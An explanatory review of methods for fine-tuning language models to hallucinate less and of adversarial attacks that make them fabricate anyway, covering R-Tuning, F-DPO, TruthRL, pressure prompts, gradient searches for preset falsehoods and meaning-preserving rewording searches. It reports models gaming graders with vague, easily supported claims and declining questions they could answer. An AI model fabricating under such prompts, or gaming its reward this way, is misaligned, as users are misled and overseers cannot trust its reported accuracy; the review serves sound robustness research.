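# Can language models fine-tuned to hallucinate less still be made to fabricate?

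## What counts as fabrication, and what it means for a fix to hold under attack

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They sometimes produce falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination or fabrication. Developers try to reduce this with further training, so that a model more often answers correctly or replies "I don't know". A model that scores well on plainly worded questions may still fabricate when a user rephrases the question, demands an answer or looks for a wording that makes it fail.

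De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, asked seven models to rate speakers' pain from 1 to 10 using transcripts that gave no basis for a rating, so the right response was to decline. The speakers were volunteers who had read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," with one hand in cold or warm water. To check that the words carried no information about pain, the researchers used a simple classifier, which predicted pain no better than chance from the transcripts but somewhat better than chance from the sound of the voices. Under a plain request, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined every time. In one version with added pressure, they told the model that an attending physician needed a rating immediately and that abstaining was "not an option", though the reply form still had a field for it. Across three wordings of this demand, the model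 declined in 37% of trials and gave a score with a stated confidence of 0.7 or higher in 53%.

In the remaining tenth of trials, the model gave a number with lower confidence. This is a different kind of failure from a confident fabrication, meaning an invented answer with high stated confidence, because the reader has some warning that the number is little more than a guess. Under the same demand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a number in 43% of its trials but a confident one in only 1%. The models stated their confidence in their replies, so the confidence figures describe what a user would see and may not match anything inside the model.

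### Hallucination, abstention and the knowledge boundary

A hallucination is content that a model presents as true but that is false or has no support in the source the model received. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of the first kind. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes an example of the second kind, which a reader can catch using only the source. An article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of it says the regulator rejected the vaccine.

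Researchers disagree about whether every factual error counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the term for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it is given. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo" is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. If the user instead provides a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is true, because it conflicts with the document. A good argument for this narrower definition is that outdated facts and invented ones need different remedies. However, it is hard for outsiders to apply, because developers seldom let anyone search their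 training data. Tests that compare answers with an answer key count "Tokyo" as an error, which fits the broader definition that includes every factual error.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of data than it first learned from. Factuality fine-tuning aims to reduce false statements by getting the model to answer correctly more often, admit ignorance more often, or both. Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary training does not already teach models to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so a developer who optimises for the score ends up with a model that guesses.

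Declining to answer is called abstention, but the boundary between abstaining and answering is unclear. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes partial abstention, in which a model says it cannot answer and then offers a supposition anyway. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) count expressions of high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstentions. Under that rule, some of GPT-5.2's low-confidence pain scores might count as abstentions, whereas De and Pavuluri counted every score as an answer and recorded its confidence separately. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same replies.

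Ideally, a model would abstain exactly when it doesn't know the answer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define the knowledge boundary as the line between questions a model can confidently answer and questions it cannot. That line is hard to locate because a model may know a fact under one wording and miss it under another. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore counts a fact as securely known if the model's probability of answering correctly is above a set threshold for every wording tested. If the probability is above the threshold for only some wordings, the fact is known but sensitive to the prompt. A fact is wholly outside the model's knowledge only if no wording can elicit it.

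In practice, researchers use a cruder measure. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. This tests one wording thoroughly but doesn't show whether another wording would have worked. An abstention also doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found models declining questions they were able to answer, and then attributing their abstention to the questions in at least 94.6% of cases.

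### Three rates that sum to 100%

For a question with one right answer, a grader can mark each reply as correct, abstained or hallucinated. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a set of short factual questions, similarly uses the grades "correct", "not attempted" and "incorrect". Each reply gets exactly one grade, so the three rates sum to 100% and none can fall without another rising.

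A low hallucination rate is easy to get. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Training can come close to producing such a model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model with R-Tuning, which teaches it to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike its training questions. Hallucinations fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but correct answers also fell, from 83.0% to 2.4%. Their own method, TruthRL, left more hallucinations than R-Tuning but produced a far more useful model.

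| Model and test | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| OpenAI gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| Before fine-tuning, GSM8K | 83.0% | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| After R-Tuning, GSM8K | 2.4% | 91.3% | 6.4% |
| After TruthRL, GSM8K | 84.6% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| Any model that declines everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The SimpleQA figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compare two different models, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one kind of training. They do show that a model can hallucinate less by abstaining more, without answering more questions correctly. The newer model's hallucination rate was 49 percentage points lower than the older model's, its abstention rate was 51 points higher, and its accuracy was two points lower. Many users would still prefer the newer model, since a wrong answer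 can do more harm than a missing one.

Some published "hallucination rates" use a different denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Calculated this way, gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate would rise from 26% to 33%, and o4-mini's from 75% to 99%. The paper's overall index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions zero. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth among the 36 tested, a result that reflects how often the other models guessed as much as how the index is designed.

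### What a tester may do

Adversarial elicitation means choosing or searching for prompts that make a model fabricate. Whether a fix holds under such an attack depends on what the attacker can do, which varies widely.

The weakest tester may only reword the question. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) requires the old and new versions to imply each other and have the same correct answer. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" may become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Changing the equation to 24 = 3p breaks these requirements because the answer changes. Adding "Respond falsely" also breaks them, because a model that then gives a wrong answer is following instructions. A rewording that meets the requirements and still draws a wrong answer is a semantically equivalent attack. Failures here matter most in everyday use, because people rephrase questions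 all the time without trying to trick anyone.

A tester with more freedom may press or mislead the model. A pressure prompt pushes for an answer through authority, urgency, a false premise or the user's own opinion. Besides the physician's demand, De and Pavuluri tried a false premise (intake notes recording significant pain) and an opinion (a listener who put the pain at about 8). Such prompts do not always push towards fabrication, so the direction of their effect has to be measured. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user who insisted on a claim raised the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41 points when the evidence supplied was neutral. The user also asked for confirmation, and the graders counted "I cannot confirm this" as an abstention, which may explain part of the rise. In the same paper, a confident statement in the assistant's own earlier turn lowered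 the abstention rate of Google's Gemma by 32 points.

A tester can also automate the search for prompts that cause fabrication. A program generates many candidate prompts, scores them by how strongly each draws out a fabrication, keeps the best and repeats. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, classify these searches by their access to the model. A black-box search uses only the model's replies, while a gray-box search also uses the probabilities the model assigns to words or parts of words. To keep the test fair, their attacker may change only the user's question, not the supplied documents. GPT-5.2's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% across three handwritten wordings of the physician's demand, which suggests how much a search could gain. The average of the three rates describes ordinary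 use, but a tester who can choose the wording would get the lowest.

A stronger tester can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With this white-box access, a program can compute how a small change to each part of the prompt would shift the output, so the search doesn't have to rely on trial and error alone. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, which companies withhold when they offer a model only through a website.

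The most powerful tester can train the model further. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can lower hallucination at first and raise it later. Wen and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data made safety-trained models behave less safely. Both findings are reasons to check whether further fine-tuning undoes factuality training, though neither shows this directly. The check matters even without an attacker, because businesses routinely fine-tune models with no hostile intent.

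### Two questions about a trained model

A fine-tuned model is vulnerable if an attack makes it hallucinate more than it does on clean prompts, the ordinary wordings of the same questions. The fine-tuning may still have been worthwhile, because the model might have done much worse under the same attack without it. Testing a fix therefore means checking both whether the attack raises the fine-tuned model's fabrication rate and whether that rate is still lower than the rate of the model before fine-tuning under the same attack.

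Many attack studies can answer only the first question. The second requires running the same attack on a model before and after factuality training. De and Pavuluri tested finished models, with no earlier version of each for comparison. Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice questions, chosen because every target model already favoured the right answer. Those questions are suitable for testing whether rewording can break a correct answer. But the hallucination rate on them is zero without an attack, so they can't show whether an improvement from training survives one.

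With those four measurements, a simple ratio shows how much of the improvement survives. Write H0 for the hallucination rate before training and H1 for the rate after it:

Retained gain = (H0 attack − H1 attack) / (H0 clean − H1 clean)

In an invented example, training cuts hallucinations on clean prompts from 40% to 20%, a gain of 20 points. Under attack, the untrained model hallucinates on 70% of questions and the trained one on 60%, a gain of 10 points. The retained gain is 10 / 20, or 0.5. The attack triples the trained model's hallucination rate, from 20% to 60%, but half of the benefit of training remains. A value of 1 would mean that the whole gain survived, 0 that none did, and a negative value that the trained model hallucinates more under attack than the untrained one.

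The ratio has three weaknesses. First, it uses percentage points, which can overstate how well a fix holds. If the attacked rates were 80% and 60%, the retained gain would be a perfect 1, although training would prevent only a quarter of the fabrications under attack, compared with half on clean prompts. Second, it is unstable when the clean gain is small, because a point or two of noise in the denominator can change it substantially. Third, a model can score well by abstaining. A model trained to decline everything would have fabrication rates of zero in both conditions, and with the first set of invented numbers it would score 70 / 40, or 1.75. The correct and abstained rates for both conditions therefore belong beside the retained gain.

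The comparison also depends on what "the same attack" means. If the attack is a fixed list of pressure prompts, both models get the same list. An attack that searches for prompts adapts to its target, so the prompts it finds against the untrained model may fail on the trained one for reasons unrelated to general robustness. Reusing them would make the training look better than it is. A fair test runs a new search on each model, with the same access and the same number of attempts.

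## How models are fine-tuned to fabricate less

Developers can train a model to fabricate less by relabelling its training questions, by showing it pairs of better and worse responses, or by rewarding answers it generates itself. Researchers have mostly tested models before and after this training with clean prompts. These tests measure how much the model improves on such prompts, but not how much of that improvement remains when a prompt pushes it to fabricate.

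### Relabelling the training questions

Ordinary fine-tuning pairs questions with correct answers, including answers the model never learned, so it never trains the model to respond "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) changed the training answers to reflect which questions the model could already answer.

In one method, researchers put each training question to the model once and compared its reply with the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the reply matched and "I am unsure" if it didn't. They then used standard fine-tuning on these extended answers, raising the probability of each word in the target text. The trained model still answers every question but adds "I am unsure" to some answers. In a variant, they replaced the answers to questions the model had gotten wrong with an expression of uncertainty, so that the model learned to abstain.

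A single reply is a crude test of knowledge, because a model can guess correctly or miss a fact that it usually gets right. Another variant works without an answer key by sampling ten replies to each question and marking the half of the questions with the most varied replies as uncertain. Wei and colleagues used their stricter 256-sample test to choose which answers to replace with "I don't know" in the version that they compared with TruthRL.

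Zhang and colleagues first tested R-Tuning, an early method, on Meta's original Llama models. They scored it mainly by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On the subjects its training had covered in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9 after R-Tuning and 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit did not always carry over to new subjects. On unfamiliar parts of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 after R-Tuning and 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

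Later tests show that relabelling can also reduce correct answers. Wei and colleagues applied their version to Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, which the model answered from memory. Its hallucination rate fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, while its correct answers fell from 40.1% to 25.8%. Since correct answers fell by about 14 points and hallucinations by only 5, the model must have been declining many questions that it used to get right.

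### Training on pairs of responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Its results depend on the quality of those preferences, and people often prefer a fluent, confident response to a correct one. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a model might produce a polished sentence naming Sydney and a bare "Canberra". If an annotator prefers the first response, DPO makes the wrong answer more likely.

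*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO to correct for this. The method, F-DPO, needs one extra label for each response, marking it as factual or hallucinated. The researchers got these labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They also had a language model insert plausible errors into correct responses to create more pairs that differ in factuality.

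F-DPO then makes two changes. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them, so that "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer. It also adds a margin to every pair with one factual and one hallucinated response. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β(g − M))

Here g is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response, compared with the starting model. The constant β controls how strongly the gap counts, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the margin M is 100 for pairs that differ in factuality and 0 for all others, which gives ordinary DPO. With a margin of 100, the model has to widen the gap by a further 100 to reach the same loss as in ordinary DPO. These pairs therefore keep changing the model long after ordinary DPO would have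 almost stopped learning from them.

On held-out prompts, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Ordinary DPO cut it only to 30.2%. Swapping the labels alone brought the rate to 28.0%, while adding the margin alone brought it to 15.0%, so the margin accounted for most of the reduction. Ordinary DPO also made some models worse, raising the rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8%, as expected if its preference data rewarded confident errors.

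The fivefold drop for Qwen3-8B probably overstates the improvement users would see. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the responses, which counted as hallucinated if they scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. F-DPO may therefore have trained Qwen3-8B to score well with this judge. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and human annotations on a sample, which is reassuring, but the labels and scores could still share errors. The held-out prompts also came from the same source as the training data. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose slightly, from 1.7% to 3.0%. The smallest Gemma model got worse even on the held-out prompts, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

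TruthfulQA, a test with fixed answers about common misconceptions, gives some independent support. Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. But the main experiments do not count correct answers and abstentions separately, so it is unknown how many correct answers are lost with F-DPO. A refusal can also score well for factuality. GPT-4o-mini gave 9 out of 10 to a reply that declined to explain how to break an agency's encryption. Widespread refusal probably does not explain the main result, though, because the judge's helpfulness score for Qwen3-8B rose from 4.8 to 7.1 on the held-out prompts.

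### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. For TruthRL, Wei and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which trains for accuracy alone.

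Both versions use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the adjustments but not their direction. Two invented groups of four answers, with that division left out, show how the rewards differ.

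| Group | Answer | Two-valued reward minus average | Three-valued reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstention, three wrong | Abstention | 0 | +0.75 |
| | Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 |
| Two correct, one abstention, one wrong | Each correct answer | +1 | +0.75 |
| | Abstention | −1 | −0.25 |
| | Wrong answer | −1 | −1.25 |

When none of the model's four replies is correct, the two-valued reward gives them all −1. None is above the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. When some replies are correct, an abstention is penalized as much as a fabrication. Abstaining therefore never scores better than guessing, and guessing occasionally scores better because the guess is right.

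With the three-valued reward, abstaining always scores better than fabricating, but it becomes more likely only when its reward of 0 is above the group's average. This happens when wrong answers in the group outnumber correct ones. Training can therefore make the model more likely to abstain on hard questions and less likely to on easy ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG and tested it on other CRAG questions, supplying retrieved documents that might contain the answer. During training, the two-valued reward quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while the three-valued reward preserved it.

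| Training | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Training for accuracy alone produced the most correct answers. Compared with that model, TruthRL answered correctly 3.7 percentage points less often, but its hallucination rate was 20.1 points lower. The difference in hallucination was largest on a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, where the accuracy-trained model hallucinated on nearly every question and TruthRL hallucinated on 15.5% and abstained on the rest. TruthRL also did better than the other methods on questions that name the candidate answers, a format that encourages guessing.

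TruthRL raised the number of correct answers above the untrained model's level, but this depended partly on the retrieved documents. Without documents, the models improved almost entirely by declining to answer more often. Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its share of correct answers slipped from 40.1% to 38.7%. Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, and its share of correct answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

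The improvement extended to three question sets not used in training. It was smaller for a stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which fell from 26.4% to 17.3% on CRAG with documents. Most research on these methods uses models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the benefit for the leading chatbots is uncertain.

Part of TruthRL's advantage seems to come from grading fresh answers throughout training. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and its hallucination rate on CRAG stayed at 43.7%. Generating new pairs after each round lowered the rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. Outdated training data may also limit R-Tuning, whose "I don't know" labels describe the model before training starts. When Wei and colleagues added similar labels to TruthRL's reward, the hallucination rate rose slightly, to 21.9%. They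 suggest that the labels went out of date as the model changed.

The choice of grader also affects the result. TruthRL normally uses a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. Replacing it with a simple rule-based checker cut hallucinations to 3.6%, but correct answers fell to about zero and the model abstained on nearly everything. A rigid checker may reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which would train the model to abstain rather than answer.

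### How sure a model has to be

The rewards set a threshold for answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering pays only if this is above zero, which gives:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

TruthRL sets the penalty for a wrong answer (λ) to 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. This matches the sampled groups, where abstaining was favored whenever wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. A penalty of 10 raises the threshold from 50% to about 91%. With no penalty, even a hopeless guess scores no worse than abstaining.

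Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold too. If the reward is c for a correct answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer, the threshold is (a − w) / (c − w). Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which give thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. At the lower threshold, the model abstained on 15.4% of CRAG questions and hallucinated on 26.9%. At the higher one, it abstained on 33.7% and hallucinated on 15.8%, but its correct answers fell from 57.7% to 50.5%.

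The reward sets the threshold for answering, but training doesn't give the model its chance of being right on a new question. The model needs an internal signal that separates the questions it will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong. Without one, its best policy would be to answer everything or decline everything, depending on its average accuracy. A prompt that made this signal overstate the model's chances could therefore bring fabrications back, even if the threshold stayed the same.

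In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested the effect of the penalty, λ, by training separate copies of a model with different values of it, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. One experiment used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties from 1 to 5, its wrong answers fell below 2%. It abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, which suggests that it could distinguish between them. With a penalty of 20, which requires 95% confidence to answer, it abstained on every puzzle.

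On MATH, a set of competition problems, the loss of correct answers grew steeply as the penalty rose. Qwen3.5-4B trained without a penalty solved 88.6% of the problems and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%.

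Stating the penalty in the prompt worked much less well than training. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they could lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and that they could abstain. The models seldom abstained, and the size of the penalty made little difference. The researchers also trained a single model on MATH with varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across these penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. The models had apparently learned a fixed habit of answering or abstaining, which a stated penalty changed only slightly.

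A model that abstains may still answer when given the same prompt again, because it samples its words at random and its reasoning can differ each time. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 each logic puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong or malformed answers rose from 3% to 7%. The researchers present repetition as a way to recover correct answers, and most of the new answers were correct. But a persistent user could also more than double the rate of wrong or malformed answers without changing the prompt.

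### Checking the reasoning and longer answers

A model can reach a correct answer through false statements, and a reward based only on the final answer would reinforce them. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore added a check on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into factual claims and compares each with a knowledge base. The model being trained earns up to 1 point for the share of claims that the knowledge base supports. It also earns 2 points for a correct final answer and 1 for declining, and loses 1 for a wrong answer. Under the final-answer rewards alone, answering earns more on average than declining only when the model's chance of being correct is above two thirds.

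On a sample of 300 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its share of refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five questions correctly both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from refusing more often. The questions were so difficult that it had few correct answers to lose. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, with five sampled replies per question, Skywork-OR1-7B's share of wrong answers fell from 57.9% to 28.4%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 7.1% to 3.3%.

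The check on reasoning seems to contribute less than the reward for declining. Ren and colleagues trained a version of the DeepSeek model without the check, and it answered 60.7% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, only three points more than full KnowRL. On the Chinese questions, it answered 41.0% wrongly, compared with 58.3% for full KnowRL. When the researchers kept the check but deducted a point for declining, so that declining scored the same as a wrong answer, the model went back to guessing and its wrong answers on SimpleQA returned to 78.7%.

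Longer responses are harder to grade because they mix true and false claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) graded them with what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. For each response, a program finds relevant passages from web pages, and a larger language model checks whether the response contradicts them. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so one false claim lowers the reward as much as ten would.

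The researchers chose an all-or-nothing reward because models exploited finer scores. When they instead scored responses by how many claims had support, Qwen3-8B drifted towards vague statements that were easy to support. Its hallucination rate in long responses fell, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its responses with another model's, also fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the win rate was 53.9%.

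The strict reward cut the share of false claims in long responses from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in false claims. The reward can miss an invented detail that the retrieved passages don't mention, because the detail doesn't contradict them. The evaluation required support for each claim, so the reported improvement doesn't depend on this gap.

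Saying "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same full reward as a correct answer. The formula above therefore gives a threshold of 1, and a model that maximised only this reward would answer only when certain. A second term in the training objective limits this by penalising drift from the starting model. The model can most easily satisfy both terms by keeping the answers that are usually right and abstaining on the others. When Chen and colleagues made the drift penalty too weak, the model produced short, uninformative replies.

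With a suitable penalty, fine-tuning reduced correct answers only modestly. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% when the prompt allowed it to say "I don't know". Its abstention rate rose to 55.2%, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and its correct answers fell from about 49% to 44%.

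Chen and colleagues also ran both tests with a prompt that required the model to give its best guess. On PopQA, the model answered 20.2% of the questions correctly before training and 20.6% after. The training had not erased what the model knew, but when the prompt ruled out abstaining, nearly four in five of its replies still failed to give the right answer.

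## How tests make models fabricate

A prompt can lead a model to fabricate by hindering its recall of a fact it knows, making it more willing to answer, or removing the option to decline. Testers often combine these methods, but training a model to abstain protects against each to a different degree.

Fine-tuning a model to hallucinate less teaches it to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold. A prompt that hinders recall lowers that chance. If the model's internal confidence signal also falls, the model can abstain, and the user loses a correct answer but doesn't get a false one. If the signal stays high, the model answers wrongly despite its training. A prompt that makes the model more willing to answer in effect lowers the threshold without changing what the model knows. The physician's demand for a pain score probably did this, and other pressure prompts may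 too. A prompt that removes the option to decline makes the threshold irrelevant. Chen and colleagues' instruction to give a best guess did this, as does a multiple-choice question with no "I don't know" option.

Automated attacks mostly search for prompt wordings that disrupt a model's recall or reasoning, sometimes in a format that also prevents it from declining to answer. Researchers have usually run these attacks on finished models without comparing them to versions from before factuality training.

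### Searching for a preset falsehood

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, chose a false answer in advance and searched for a prompt that would produce it. They collected common-knowledge questions that the model answered correctly, then falsified each answer by replacing part of it. For a question about who won the 2020 US presidential election, the preset answer named Donald Trump. The search looks for the prompt x that makes the false answer y as probable as possible:

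maximise log p(y | x)

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a program can't adjust it by tiny amounts. It can, however, use the gradient, which describes how the log-probability of the false answer would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. For a token with representation e, the estimated benefit of swapping in another token with representation e′ is:

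benefit ≈ (e′ − e) · gradient at that position

The program uses the gradient to list the most promising token swaps at every position in the prompt. It tests a random sample of new prompts that each make one of these swaps, keeps the one that makes the false answer most probable, and repeats. Computing the gradient requires white-box access to the model.

Yao and colleagues ran one search that started from the real question and could replace only a few tokens, and another that started from random tokens with no constraint on meaning. The second produced strings that look like nonsense to a person. People judged whether the model's reply matched the preset falsehood. On Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chatbot, the altered questions succeeded 92.3% of the time and the nonsense prompts 80.8%. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the rates were 53.8% and 30.8%. Lengthening the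 nonsense prompts from 10 tokens to 30 raised their success rate on Llama 2 from 23.1% to 65.4%. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests the test had only about 26 questions.

The nonsense prompts show that a program with access to the weights can often force a chosen sentence out of a model. They are weaker evidence about recall, because they contain no recognisable question. Some also contain hints. While searching for a prompt that would make Vicuna name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple, the program swapped in the token "Barry". The altered questions have similar problems. Many contain garbled fragments, and in one about the start of the Second World War, "when" became "where". Yao and colleagues say the altered questions roughly preserve meaning, but they enforced this only by limiting how many tokens were replaced. They take the results as evidence that hallucination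 is a basic property of language models.

They also tested a defence that needs no further training. Before replying, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come first. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible:

Entropy = −Σ p log p

Vicuna's entropy was usually low for ordinary questions and higher for attacks, so the researchers made it refuse whenever the entropy passed a threshold. At a threshold of 1.6, it answered every ordinary question and refused 46.1% of the nonsense prompts and 61.5% of the altered questions. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also block some ordinary questions.

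The entropy check imposes abstention from outside the model. Its partial success suggests that the attacks often left detectable uncertainty, which training to abstain might teach a model to use. But the first token can be uncertain for harmless reasons, such as when there are several equally good ways to begin a sentence. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for prompts that keep the entropy low.

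### Making questions harder to read

*The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) describes an attack that changes a question's style, making it less formal, less concrete and harder to read, though still readable. Real users' questions vary a great deal in all three ways. The researchers tested the attack with TruthfulQA questions on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, whose weights are not public. They scored each answer's factual error from 0 to 10, with 10 being the worst.

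They also compared defences on clean and attacked questions, which lets us calculate a retained gain. One defence, HonestLLM, works through the prompt without changing the model's weights. With GPT-4o, the average error scores were as follows.

| Set-up | Clean questions | Attacked questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 2.94 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o with HonestLLM | 1.84 | 3.36 |
| Reduction from the defence | 1.10 | 1.42 |

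Using error scores in place of hallucination rates, and the defence in place of training, gives:

Retained gain = (4.78 − 3.36) / (2.94 − 1.84) = 1.42 / 1.10 ≈ 1.29

The defence cut the error score by more points under attack than on clean questions, but by a slightly smaller proportion (30% against 37%). By either measure, most of its benefit survived the attack. A tester who looked only at the defended model would have seen its error score rise by 83% under attack, from 1.84 to 3.36, and might have concluded that the defence had failed. The attack made both models worse, and the defended model under attack did worse than the undefended model on clean questions.

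By contrast, FreshPrompt, a defence that adds retrieved information to the prompt, didn't reduce GPT-4o's errors on either clean or attacked questions, so there was no gain to retain under attack. On Gemini 2.0, it reduced errors on both. A defence's value under attack can therefore depend heavily on the model it protects.

These figures don't show whether fine-tuning holds up, because the researchers didn't include it among the defences they compared. An instruction in the prompt is present however the user words the question, but a trained habit of abstaining might depend on how closely the question resembles the training data. The scores also average over all answers, so they don't show how often the defended model avoided an error by declining to answer. *The Illusionist's Prompt* is also inconsistent about which model was tested, naming GPT-4o mini in the set-up and GPT-4o in the results.

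### Searching among equivalent rewordings

A style change can alter what a question asks, which would make a wrong answer hard to interpret. SECA, the attack that Liang and colleagues developed, therefore treats preserved meaning as a condition of the search. The original question is x₀, the rewording is x, and y is the letter of the wrong option that the model finds most likely:

maximise log P(y | x), where x is equivalent to x₀ and reads naturally

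Two auxiliary language models help enforce these conditions. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes three rewordings of each of three current candidates. Its instructions vary at random so that it doesn't keep producing the same sentence. The program then measures the probability of the wrong letter under each rewording and discards any rewording that doesn't beat the best so far.

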